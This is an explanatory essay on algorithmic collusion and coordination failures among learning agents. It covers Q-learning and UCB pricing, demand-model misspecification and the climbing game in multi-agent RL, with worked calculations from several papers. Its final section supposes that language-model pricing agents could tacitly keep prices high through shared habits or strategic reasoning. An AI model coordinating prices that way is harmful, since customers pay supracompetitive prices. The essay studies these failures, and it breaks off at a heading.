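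Calvano and colleagues note that a standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against optimistic starting values when the environment keeps changing. A market of learning sellers is clearly such an environment. High starting values push an agent to try every price early, while its rival is also changing prices, but don't prompt it to retry those prices after the rival has settled.

The reply seems right about the simulations, but it does not make the learning failure a peculiarity of optimistic agents. Neutral starting values can lead to lock-in too if exploration stops abruptly, as a calculation in Asker and colleagues' market shows. Suppose both sellers choose prices at random for a long time, record what each price earns on average, and then stop exploring. Against a rival choosing evenly between 0 and 10, a price p above cost wins the market with probability (10 − p)/10, so its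 average profit is

(p − 2)(10 − p)/10

This is highest at p = 6, where it equals 1.6. Both sellers therefore charge 6, share the market and earn 2 each, which is more than any estimate in either table. Both conditions for a resting point hold. A seller could now earn more than 2 by charging any price between 4 and 6, and would earn 3.9 at 5.9, but the sellers formed their estimates for those prices when their rival was choosing at random.

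A little more exploration would end this coordination. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, an agent that tried 5.9 twice while its rival charged 6 would raise its estimate for 5.9 from 1.6 to about 2.04, enough to make 5.9 its preferred price. The agent has to do some exploring after its rival has settled on a price, however much it explored before.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study this kind of routine in *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. The firms first randomise their prices and then exploit what they have estimated, and they too end up at supracompetitive prices.

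### Exploration that fades too soon

Insufficient exploration may also explain the results of an experiment with batteries in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023). A few firms each used a Q-learning program to buy, store and sell electricity, based only on past market prices and the firm's own payoffs. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of the project by Abada and Lambin, had treated the excess profits of these deliberately simple programs as a lower bound on the problem. The 2023 article instead suggests that imperfect exploration may be the cause and that excessive sophistication need not be.

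*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) tests the idea in two ways, first by analysing two memoryless Q-learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both compete. At some point in learning, both agents may estimate that cooperating yields more than competing. If exploration fades too quickly after that, they keep cooperating, observe the good results of joint cooperation and never learn to compete. If exploration stays constant, they do not settle on cooperation.

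The second test was a simulated market in which firms choose quantities and remember the previous period. Abada and colleagues let exploration fall to a final rate of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The more the agents explored, the less often they ended up cooperating. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents had no memory and so could not learn to punish. Agents with memory can learn to punish, and frequent random moves would disrupt that punishment as well as correct learning errors.

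Constant exploration does not guarantee steady competition either, at least over the length of a simulation. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated memoryless agents that explore at constant rates and found that, for some settings, they alternate between phases of mutual cooperation and mutual competition. Abada and colleagues' result concerns where the agents finally converge, but agents that keep cycling can earn supracompetitive profits in the meantime.

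### A theory of lock-in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, extend the conditions for a resting point to patient sellers that remember the last round's prices. Their agents explore until a fixed deadline and then always charge the price with the highest estimate. If δ is the discount factor, the sellers stay at a shared price p* for ever when, at the deadline:

- p* has the highest estimate, both after the prices the sellers have just charged and after a round in which both charge p*.
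- After a round in which both charge p*, no other price has an estimate above π(p*, p*)/(1 − δ), the value of charging p* for ever.

When δ is zero, the second condition is the same as the one for Asker and colleagues' impatient sellers. The error can be small. For the two patient sellers at 1.70 in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market, the limit is 6.08, slightly below 6.42, the true value of undercutting a rival that does not respond.

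Both conditions depend only on the agents' estimates at the deadline. Two agents that meet them may charge p* regardless of what the other just did, or they may return to the competitive price if one of them cuts its price.

Chica and colleagues then prove that learning can reach these conditions from a table in which every estimate is zero. Such a table favours no price, but it is pessimistic, because profits in their model are never negative and any price that earns something moves ahead of the untried ones. The agents explore by softmax, a rule that gives prices with higher estimates a higher probability. If all the sellers happen to draw the same profitable price in every round before the deadline, its estimate grows while the alternatives stay at zero. They then keep that price for good, and never learn that undercutting pays. For n firms with m + 1 prices each, the probability of lock-in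 is at least the product, over all firms i and exploration rounds t, of

1 / (1 + m·exp(−yᵢₜ/βₜ))

where yᵢₜ is a floor for the estimate that the shared price has built up by round t, and βₜ sets how random the choices are. Less exploration, faster learning and a more profitable price all raise this guaranteed probability.

The product is still very small. Because y is zero in the first two rounds, the product cannot exceed 1/(m + 1)²ⁿ, which is about 1 in 50,000 for two firms with fifteen prices. Each further round of exploration lowers it. Chica and colleagues point out that they count only one path to lock-in, so the true probability may be much higher.

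The analysis also covers starting estimates drawn at random, which may happen to favour one price so strongly that exploration cannot undo the advantage. In this case, the proof holds only when exploration is very short. The learning rates of all the exploration rounds must add up to less than 0.25, which allows two rounds at α = 0.1 or 24 at α = 0.01. For two firms with fifteen prices, the guaranteed minimum probability of lock-in is below 1 in 10⁵²⁹. Such calculations prove that lock-in can happen, but not how often to expect it.

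The argument from all-zero estimates applies equally to the competitive price, provided that price earns a positive profit. Lock-in therefore explains why sellers stay at a price, but not why they settle on high prices more often than low ones. In Asker and colleagues' market, falling estimates explain that difference.

A lone seller can also get stuck. Chica and colleagues trace the mechanism to Rothschild's 1974 work on a seller that does not know the demand for its product. Even if the seller experiments optimally, it may settle on a price that is not the most profitable.

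### Would a seller gain by learning better?

In Asker and colleagues' basic market, a firm has no reason to replace a program that misses such obvious profits, because asynchronous updating never leaves it worse off than perfect synchronous updating, whatever its rival chooses. Two asynchronous sellers end at an average price of about 8.1, but if either switches to synchronous updating, the price falls to 2.13 for both. The better learner finds the profitable cut, its rival's estimates adjust, and soon neither earns much.

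Abada and colleagues found the opposite in their market, where programs that use neural networks to learn a pricing policy directly consistently earned more than the Q-learning programs they faced. A manager who expected a rival to use Q-learning would therefore do better with the more advanced program. The difference may come from the kind of competition. When firms set prices for identical goods, a price cut takes the rival's whole market and forces it to respond, whereas a firm that chooses quantities can expand and leave its rival a smaller but still profitable share.

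Conjeaud lets each firm choose only its program's constant exploration rate. If neither program explores, both can earn more than the Nash profit in the long run. If just one explores, the other settles on the competitive action and earns more than the Nash profit, while the explorer earns less. Conjeaud proves that both firms earn more than the Nash profit in every equilibrium of this choice. In the simulations, each firm tried to exploit the other's slower learning, so both explored more than was best for their joint profits. This reduced the collusion but did not end it.

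## How do the errors of separate agents come to match?

An agent that errs alone mostly helps its rival, as the over-cautious trader did in Dou and colleagues' market. All the agents gain only if they make the same error at about the same time, even though none shares its estimates or plans. Their errors can match because each agent's profit from an action depends on what the others do in that round, so the agents can learn related lessons even if they make their random choices separately.

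### Switching together

Banchio and Mantegazza found such a link in a game with two actions. Two agents each hold 2 dollars and choose whether to put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally, whether or not they paid in. With g at 1.8, the payoffs are:

- 3.60 each if both pay in
- 1.80 for the one that pays in and 3.80 for the other, if only one does
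- 2.00 each if neither does

Keeping the money earns 0.20 more whatever the other agent does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which paying in is cooperation and keeping the money is defection.

The agents are memoryless Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.05. They choose at random in 10% of rounds, so each plays its lower-ranked action in 5% of them. Suppose they ignore future payoffs, which keeps the numbers small, and have been cooperating for some time. One cycle can then run as follows:

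| Estimates | A: cooperate | A: defect | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While both cooperate | 3.51 | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| After A defects once at random | 3.51 | 3.515 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| After both defect once | 3.51 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.38 |

A defects at random and earns 3.80, which raises its estimate for defecting just above its estimate for cooperating. B cooperated in that round and earned only 1.80, so its estimate for cooperating drops below its estimate for defecting. Both agents therefore defect in the next round and earn 2.00 each. That lowers both agents' estimates for defecting below their estimates for cooperating, so they return to cooperating together.

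While both agents were defecting, each still valued cooperation at more than 3.40, although cooperating against a defector earns only 1.80. An agent would have discovered this if it had gone back to cooperating while the other still defected. Further random defections against a cooperating partner slowly raise the estimates for defecting, and the cycle repeats. An observer would see a price cut, a short price war and a return to high prices, even though the agents cannot remember any past moves.

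Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They approximate the learning process in continuous time and find that lasting cooperation of this kind is possible only if the exploration rate ε satisfies

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, the limit on ε is about 67%, whereas most studies use 10% or less. With ε at 10%, g must exceed about 1.1. Their formula for the share of time spent cooperating gives about 99% for the agents above. The derivation assumes both agents start with the same estimates. Without that assumption, the system behaves chaotically, but the formula still fits the simulations reasonably well. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection.

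The agents make this error because they learn about their two actions at different speeds. While cooperating, an agent updates its estimate for cooperation in 95% of rounds and its estimate for defection in 5%. Banchio and Mantegazza define an action's relative learning rate as its updating speed divided by the sum of the speeds for all actions. They prove that in any prisoner's dilemma, some range of unequal rates lets two agents with the same algorithm sustain this partial cooperation. If an agent's relative learning rates are all equal, it learns to play the dominant action, whatever algorithms its opponents use.

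The example shows why. Suppose agent A updated both estimates in every round, using what each action would have earned. Defecting earns 0.20 more against either move, so the estimate for defecting minus the estimate for cooperating would move a twentieth of the way to 0.20 each round. Starting from 3.50 for defecting and 3.51 for cooperating, A would rank defection first after one round and would never change back. The other agent could still move in step with A, but this would no longer distort A's comparison. Asker and colleagues' synchronous sellers update this way, and Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such sellers end at one of that market's two competitive prices even if they also explore a little at random.

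### Experimenting together

Coupled agents at least run their experiments separately. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers whose experiments themselves coincide. Each seller uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives every price an index,

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the seller has charged that price. The seller charges the price with the highest index. A neglected price gains a growing bonus until the seller tries it again, so a UCB seller never stops testing, and a monopolist using the algorithm is guaranteed to find its best price.

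Suppose two such sellers choose between a high and a low price, with no chance variation in profits. Each tries both prices once in the first two rounds. If they use the same order, each records the profit from high against high and from low against low. If they use opposite orders, each records high against low and low against high. In both cases the two sellers hold identical records after round two, and because the algorithm then makes no random choices, they charge the same price in every later round. Each keeps testing the low price, ever more rarely, but more testing of this sort would not help, because its rival always runs the same test in the same round. Jointly low prices earn less than jointly high ones, so the share of low-price rounds falls to zero.

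With linear demand, the size of the error is easy to calculate. In the main simulations of Hansen and colleagues, a seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′

and has no costs. The Nash price is 0.40 and the joint monopoly price 0.80. When both charge 0.40, each sells 0.36. Raising the price to 0.50 alone would cut a seller's sales to 0.27, but if the rival makes the same change in the same round, sales fall only to 0.33. A seller that ignores its rival then attributes a loss of 0.03 to a price rise that would have cost it 0.09, and demand looks a third as sensitive to price as it is.

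Hansen and colleagues work out the two extremes for sellers that fit a straight line to their own prices and sales. If the two prices always move together, the fitted line is 0.48 − 0.3p, and the best price on it is 0.48/0.6, or 0.80. If the prices vary independently, each seller estimates the slope of 0.9 correctly, the rival's average price goes into the intercept, and both settle at 0.40. The same algebra covers the cases in between. If a rival's price tends to be higher by r when a seller's own price is higher by 1, two identical sellers settle at

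p = 0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6r)

When r is 0.5, the price is about 0.53, a third of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. UCB sellers do not fit a line, but the average they record for each price comes largely from rounds in which the rival charged a similar price.

In the simulations, the sellers chose among 91 prices for two million rounds, and random noise blurred the profits they observed:

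| Largest random error in observed profit | Median price | Runs ending with prices within one cent of each other |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

Noise has the opposite effect here from its effect in Dou and colleagues' trading market, where chance losses created the bias. It gives the two sellers different records, so their tests no longer happen at the same time, and each learns what a low price earns against a high one.

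When both sellers instead picked a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged the one with the best average profit, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. Banchio and Mantegazza's coupled agents also explore at random but keep cooperating, probably because they weight past payoffs differently. With a fixed learning rate of 0.05, one bad payoff was enough to change agent B's ranking, so the two agents switched at almost the same time. One payoff hardly changes an average over a million rounds, so the sellers' choices have time to diverge.

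Hansen and colleagues also looked for signs of the mechanism in the prices that two leading sellers charged for each of 830 popular products on Amazon. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, had more closely correlated prices and higher prices relative to other sellers. Programs that track competitors' prices do not seem to explain the correlation, since its median was 0.54 where neither seller appeared to use one and 0.14 where both did. But the data don't include the sellers' algorithms or costs. Shared cost changes would also make prices move together, so the evidence for correlated experiments in real markets is weak.

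Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that simultaneous experiments also explain the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 simulations. Those agents explore at random, so they do not test the same price in the same round, but they explore on the same schedule. Each forms its early estimates while the other is still experimenting, and exploration then fades for both at the same pace, before either has corrected those estimates.

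Lambin reports that prices in the 2020 market are above the competitive level even when the agents have no memory. In Calvano and colleagues' 2023 simulations, memoryless agents' prices fell to about cost, but those agents sold identical goods, so a small price cut won every buyer. Products differ in the 2020 market, so undercutting gains much less, and a small error in the agents' estimates is enough to hide the gain.

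### Fitting a demand curve that leaves out rivals

Many firms estimate a demand curve from past prices and sales and charge the price that looks best on it. If the curve has no term for competitors' prices, the error in the linear example can arise. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied such sellers in 2015, and Hansen and colleagues summarise the results. Sellers that know the true slope and estimate only the intercept reach the Nash price. Those that know the intercept and estimate only the slope reach the joint monopoly price, because they attribute the whole effect of the rival's price to their own. If sellers know neither, prices can settle above or below the competitive level, depending on where they start.

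That leaves open which outcome to expect from an ordinary start. Baek and colleagues, whose paper now has the title *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, give an answer for firms that at first set prices independently. Each firm's sales are

a − b × (own price) + c × (rivals' average price) + a random shock

with b larger than c. For a number of rounds, each firm draws prices at random around a mean of its own. After that, it refits a straight line to its whole history of prices and sales in every round, and charges the price that would maximise revenue on that line.

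Since the starting prices are independent, the first fitted line has no bias from correlation. Each firm's first calculated price is the true best response to its rivals' average price m during exploration:

(a + cm) / 2b

If every firm explored at prices above its best response, they all then cut their prices, and these joint cuts enter every firm's history. A cut that rivals match brings in few new customers, so demand looks insensitive to price and the firms stop cutting too early. If every firm explored below its best response, they all raise prices, lose few customers because their rivals are raising prices too, and then raise them further.

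Baek and colleagues prove that the firms keep moving in the same direction, so the correlation persists. If all firms explored above their best responses, prices stay above the Nash level throughout. If all explored below, prices start low but rise above the Nash level after a finite time and stay there. The proof applies to the limit in which both phases are long.

With a and b at 1 and c at 0.5, the Nash price is about 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. If one firm explores around 0.80, the condition for staying above the Nash price holds as long as the other explores around a price above 0.70. When all firms explore around the same price, with very little random variation and a very long second phase, the theorem gives the final price. Firms that start anywhere from the Nash price to the monopoly price stay there, while those that start below the Nash price end at the monopoly price, so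 a low starting price leads to the worst result for customers. In 2,500 simulated runs with both firms exploring around 0.66, just under the Nash price, about a quarter stayed near the Nash price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

With two firms, the starting condition covers at least a quarter of all combinations of starting prices. With many firms, it becomes very unlikely if they choose their starting prices independently across the whole range, but its probability is still at least a quarter in a model where those prices cluster within a common band. Firms that start on opposite sides of their best responses first move in opposite directions, and their prices can end below the Nash level. More random variation during exploration brings prices closer to the Nash level because it adds price changes that rivals do not share.

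Baek and colleagues also simulated Boston's rental market, treating 801 representative apartments as separate firms. After 50 rounds of exploration and 450 of estimation, rents ended above the Nash level for most of the starting prices they tried. Rents were closest to the Nash level when exploration had centred on it. In a second set of runs starting 20% above or below Nash, most of the increase came within 50 rounds of estimation. The simulation assumes that the rents observed in the data are the Nash outcome, so it shows what such software could do in a market like Boston's, but not whether tenants there already overpay.

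### When prices stay competitive

In this model, the firms stop experimenting once the estimation phase begins. Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which firms with similarly incomplete demand models keep adding independent random changes to their prices. In both papers, prices converge to the Nash level unless something else links the firms' behavior, such as correlated experiments or imitation.

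*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies how much experimentation this takes. Its sellers face noisy linear demand, estimate it by least squares, and add a random change to each price they calculate. A seller is "informed" if its demand model includes rivals' prices and "oblivious" if it doesn't.

If all sellers are oblivious and let their random changes shrink over time, within certain limits, their average prices converge to values that depend on chance. These values can fall anywhere on a continuum, with each point corresponding to a different correlation between the sellers' prices. If the random changes keep a constant size, prices converge to the Nash outcome. The proof requires exploration to be strong relative to the influence of rivals' prices. In simulations, prices converged even when this condition was missed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

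High prices in the shrinking-exploration simulations also depended on symmetry between the sellers. In a market with a Nash price of about 1.56 and a collusive price of about 2.08, two oblivious sellers that reduced exploration at the same rate mostly settled on prices above Nash. When one seller reduced exploration much more slowly than the other, prices clustered tightly around Nash. The theory partly explains this difference. A seller whose prices vary much more than its rivals' gets a nearly unbiased estimate of demand and learns to respond well to their average prices, while the rivals generally keep making errors.

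Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers would compete to explore more until all of them explored at a constant rate and prices became competitive. They also prove that, under some conditions, informed sellers reach the Nash outcome with or without oblivious sellers in the market, and earn more than the oblivious sellers. Under those conditions, a seller does better by modelling its rivals, whatever the others choose.

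This argument about incentives is less convincing than the convergence results. The comparison assigns two oblivious sellers less than Nash revenue because it assumes that both explore at a constant rate forever. They would do so to reduce regret, but lower regret does not necessarily mean higher earnings. In the example market, each seller earns about 2.44 a round at the Nash price and 2.60 at the collusive one. Two sellers that had drifted near the collusive price would lose revenue if one explored more and prices fell to Nash. The synchronous seller that ended the high prices in Asker and colleagues' market was in the same position.

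### Do the algorithms have to be identical?

Identical programs are not enough. Baek and colleagues cite a proof in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) that a class of learning algorithms, which track average payoffs, converges to the Nash outcome when sellers use them against each other.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) examines when learning agents settle on the high price. Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, know nothing about the game or the opponent, and track each action's average payoff. Two agents with the same deterministic algorithm always end up at the high price, which extends the UCB result to other algorithms. Two agents that keep making random choices at a constant rate never do so in the long run. Agents whose randomness fades sometimes do, depending on chance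 events early in learning.

Douglas and colleagues trace these differences to synchronicity, which is how often the other agent plays the same action in the same round. Suppose jointly high prices pay 0.8 each, jointly low prices pay 0.4, and undercutting pays 1 to the cheaper seller and nothing to the other. If the rival matches a seller's price in a share s of rounds, whichever price the seller picks, the average payoffs it records are

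- high price: 0.8s
- low price: 0.4s + (1 − s)

The high price looks better to a seller once s exceeds about 0.71. If the rival's choices were independent of the seller's, the low price would look better no matter how often the rival priced high. Sellers running different programs could reach a high s by chance, and running copies of the same program doesn't guarantee one. Douglas and colleagues found that a little randomness or asymmetry in how UCB agents break ties may not be enough to prevent the high-price outcome.

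Hansen and colleagues paired a UCB seller with a very different program that copied its price in real time. The pair charged the same prices as a monopolist at every noise level. Copying also makes undercutting unprofitable, so this pair meets the definition of strategic coordination, even though the UCB seller has only misread its demand.

Differences between agents help most when they break the common timing or give one agent better information. Wu and Zeevi's unequal exploration rates are one example. Abada and Lambin report that a regulator may be able to prevent seemingly collusive outcomes by requiring decentralised learning.

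Similar starting data may be harder to avoid than similar software. Firms usually experiment close to current market prices, as Baek and colleagues note, so competitors tend to start in the same range. Baek and colleagues also prove that, for two firms, the final prices lie inside or on the edge of the region that leads to supracompetitive pricing, wherever exploration began. If the firms later start again and experiment around those prices, they will already be aligned from the first round of learning.

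## Can the same failures harm agents that share a goal?

Sellers and traders can profit from a shared error because other people bear the cost. In a team whose members all receive the same reward, a shared error benefits nobody, but learning agents can still settle on one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a bad joint outcome can persist "with no conflict of interest anywhere in the game", because any agent that abandons that outcome on its own takes a risk.

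The usual cause is relative overgeneralization. Wei and Luke (2016) explain in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that an agent that judges each action by its average result will favour one that does fairly well whatever its partners do. While the partners are still exploring, an action that works well only when they match it has a poor average result, even if it is part of the best joint outcome.

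### The climbing game

The standard example comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose a, b or c without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff. The averages show what each action earns against a partner that chooses at random:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c | Agent 1's average |
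|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both play a. But early in learning both agents choose almost at random, so both rank c first and start by playing it together, which yields 5. Agent 1 then discovers that b yields 6 against c. Once agent 1 switches, agent 2 discovers that b yields 7 against b. Both agents keep playing b, because playing a against b loses 30. In the run that Claus and Boutilier show, the agents followed this path within 2,500 rounds and never reached 11.

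Over-pruning in the trading market required losses caused by chance, but the payoffs here are not random. Each agent's low estimate for *a* is accurate while its partner explores and becomes misleading only later, when the partner could learn to match.

Occasional random moves don't get the agents out. If each plays a with probability p and b otherwise, their average payoff is

7 − 74p + 78p²

which stays below 7 until p exceeds about 0.95. For small p, the cost of moving alone grows with p, while the benefit of moving together grows only with p². *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves that agents which adjust their probabilities gradually can get trapped in this way.

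Seeing the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that kept a separate estimate for every pair of actions. Such an agent can know that the reward is 11 when both agents choose *a*, but it still ranks its own actions by their average reward, weighted by how likely it thinks each of its partner's actions is. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same problem in a newer design, where a shared estimator uses all the agents' actions during training. In the climbing game, this shared estimator gives the agents the same learning signal, on average, as separate estimators would.

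### Discounting low results

Several corrections assume that an early low result may be due to a partner's exploration. The most extreme, distributed Q-learning, keeps the best result each action has produced and ignores anything lower. Both agents then value action a at 11 and choose it.

Hysteretic learning is more moderate. It makes the usual Q-learning update when a result is above the current estimate, but replaces the learning rate α with a smaller rate β when the result is below it.

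With α at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the estimate for a settles roughly where upward and downward corrections balance. Against a random partner, that means

0.1(11 − Q) = 0.01[(Q + 30) + Q]

so Q is about 6.7. The same calculation gives agent 1 about 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and gives agent 2 about 3.3 for b and 5.4 for c. Both now rank a first.

Lenient learning forgives low results early on and gradually stops doing so. In Wei and Luke's version, it works as follows:

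1. Each action starts with a "temperature" T of 50, which falls by 0.5% every time the agent plays that action.
2. A result at least as high as the current estimate always updates it.
3. A lower result updates the estimate only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where the designer sets θ.
4. The agent chooses almost at random while its temperatures are high. Once their average falls below 2, it always plays the action with the highest estimate.

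With θ at 1, the agent ignores about 98% of low results at first, but only about 5% once it has played the action 1,000 times. By then it is close to an ordinary Q-learner.

### The cost of optimism

When rewards are noisy, agents using these rules can't distinguish a partner's exploration from bad luck, so they overrate actions with variable payoffs. Wei and Luke used two noisy versions of the climbing game with the same average payoffs. In the partly noisy version, when both agents choose b, they receive 14 or 0 with equal chance. A distributed learner remembers the 14 and prefers b to a, although the average reward when both choose b is only 7.

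In the fully noisy version, every payoff varies. With the same two rates, the hysteretic calculation gives agent 1 values of about 8.3 for b and 7.0 for a, and gives agent 2 values of about 9.2 for c and 6.7 for a. Agent 1 would therefore start with b and agent 2 with c, a combination whose payoff averages 6.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on each version, after tuning its settings for that version. The share of runs that ended at the best joint action was:

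| Method | No noise | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The 17% success rate for ordinary Q-learning looks like luck. Its best setting in the noiseless game used no random exploration. If all estimates start at zero, agents learn nothing from the three combinations that give a reward of 0, and keep choosing at random until they hit one of the other six. Both agents choose a in only one of those six, and they can't reach it after hitting any of the others, so they succeed one time in six.

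Lenient learning handles noise best, but it is slow, and the designer has to match the leniency to the noise. Wei and Luke set θ to 10 million in the noiseless game and to 10 in the fully noisy one. An agent acts on inflated estimates if it stays lenient for too long and goes back to c if it stops too soon.

The same inflation can occur in neural networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the value estimates of hysteretic deep Q-learners rise as the learners become more optimistic, which may make them perform worse.

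Optimism can also fail without noise when two outcomes are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents get 10 if both play a or both play c, but lose 10 if one plays a and the other c. If both play b, they get a safe 2. Purely optimistic agents did badly because a and c looked equally good to them, so they could not settle on the same one. Agents that weighted each action's best payoff by the chance that their partner would match it reached 10 every time. To estimate that chance, they had to see their partner's past actions.

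### Exploring together

Another approach is to make agents try the risky action at the same time, which rarely happens by chance. If two agents in the climbing game each choose at random in 10% of rounds, both will explore action a in the same round about once in 900 rounds. Five agents with three actions each, exploring at the same rate, would all explore a given action together about once in 24 million rounds.

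Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by keeping a short list of promising joint actions and having all agents try the same one together. They tested the method in a small game where three matched choices had payoffs of 8, 7 and 6. After training, they changed the payoffs to 6, 7 and 8. The method switched to the new best choice, but WQMIX, an established method for training teams, did not. However, it requires agents to communicate during training to agree on which joint action to try. Sheng et al. (2026), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, instead let agents negotiate their choices, and prove that this avoids relative overgeneralization under certain conditions.

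Without communication, one agent could commit to the risky action until its partner follows. Suppose agent 1 switches from b to a and keeps playing it. Agent 2 is an ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that chooses at random in 10% of rounds and still estimates the value of a at −6.33. It soon switches to c, which yields 0 against a, and tries a about once in 30 rounds. It needs about five such trials to rank a first, so the team earns almost nothing for about 150 rounds. The team then needs roughly 300 rounds at the better outcome to make up the loss. Claus and Boutilier point out that agents that heavily discount future rewards may not find this sacrifice worthwhile.

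Agents that explore separately can even lose a good joint choice they have already learned. Wei and Luke describe lenient agents that had learned to play action *a* together, then abandoned it after one agent's random moves made it look bad. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep Q-learners also cooperated less the more they explored, on average over 30 runs per setting. Those agents were not a pure team, because each could gain by defecting. Still, the constant exploration that lowered prices in several pricing models can do harm where the aim is cooperation.

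### Does the problem persist in deep learning?

The same failures can harm agents that share a goal when acting alone carries a heavy penalty. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a popular way of training teams, in which a network combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the whole team. In QMIX, a standard version, raising one agent's estimate can never lower the team's. The network therefore has trouble representing an action that is good only if a partner joins in.

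Their test had eight predators hunting prey, with at least two needed for a capture. A predator that tried to capture prey alone was penalized 0, 2 or 5 points, depending on the version of the test. With no penalty, every method did well. As the penalty grew, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing prey, and their scores fell to about zero. WQMIX did adequately with the moderate penalty but not with the largest.

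Tao and colleagues' own method did best even at a penalty of 5. It learns in rounds. Each round subtracts the payoff of the solution found so far from every payoff and sets negative results to zero. If agents in the climbing game had settled on 7, subtracting it would leave 4 when both choose a and zero for every other combination. The −30 penalties would disappear, and a would have the highest average payoff.

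The method still has to encounter the good combinations. In randomly generated games with three agents and five actions each, where only 5 of the 125 combinations paid a positive reward, it always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of 32,768 combinations were positive, and even the new method struggled. QMIX was competitive, however, in battles from the video game StarCraft II. Tao and colleagues explain that a single agent's action at one step makes little difference there.

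Agents that share a goal can settle for a worse outcome even when their value estimates are exact. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two agents exact values in a small grid world, which ruled out sampling error. Agents that maximised their average reward still mostly settled in a safe position instead of the best one, where a partner's slip would bring a 10-point penalty. Optimistic agents mostly chose the best position.

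The benefit was much smaller when two agents had to balance a ball on a table. Over ten runs, ordinary Q-learning averaged 167.1 points, hysteretic learning 167.9 and the best optimistic method 169.2. The gap between the best and the worst is about 1% and could easily be due to chance, since ordinary Q-learning's scores had a standard deviation of 4.1.

### Who notices the loss?

A team stuck at 7 in the climbing game scores 4 points less than it could every round. Its owner therefore has a reason to find and fix the fault, unlike firms that profit from a shared error.

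The owner may not know that anything is wrong, though. A steady score of 7 does not show that 11 was possible, so this failure is harder to notice than predators catching nothing. Comparing methods may not reveal it either. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) observes that a leading evaluation protocol for cooperative learning compares methods only with each other. If all of them settle on the safe action, none will look bad.

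An owner who does find the fault can change every agent at once, which competing firms cannot do without cooperating. This matters because making only one agent lenient may achieve nothing. In the noiseless climbing game, two of Wei and Luke's lenient agents reached the best outcome in 9,999 of 10,000 runs. A lenient agent paired with an ordinary Q-learner on default settings did so in only 27 of 10,000.

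## Do language-model agents fail in the same way?

A Q-learning agent starts with no information about how to set a price and learns only by updating its estimates. A language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, starts with tendencies learned from large amounts of text. It usually adapts by reading a record of past results in its prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. It can also write out reasoning about what a rival will do next.

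Several such agents could therefore end up with the same harmful behaviour for three different reasons:

- **Poor exploration:** each agent commits to an option after a few trials and stops testing the others.
- **Shared habits:** agents built on the same or similar models make the same choice in the same situation, even before they have any results to learn from.
- **Strategic reasoning:** each agent keeps its price high because it expects rivals to answer a cut, and it answers theirs.

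These causes can combine. An agent that avoids price cuts for fear of a price war never finds out whether one would follow.

### Committing after a few trials

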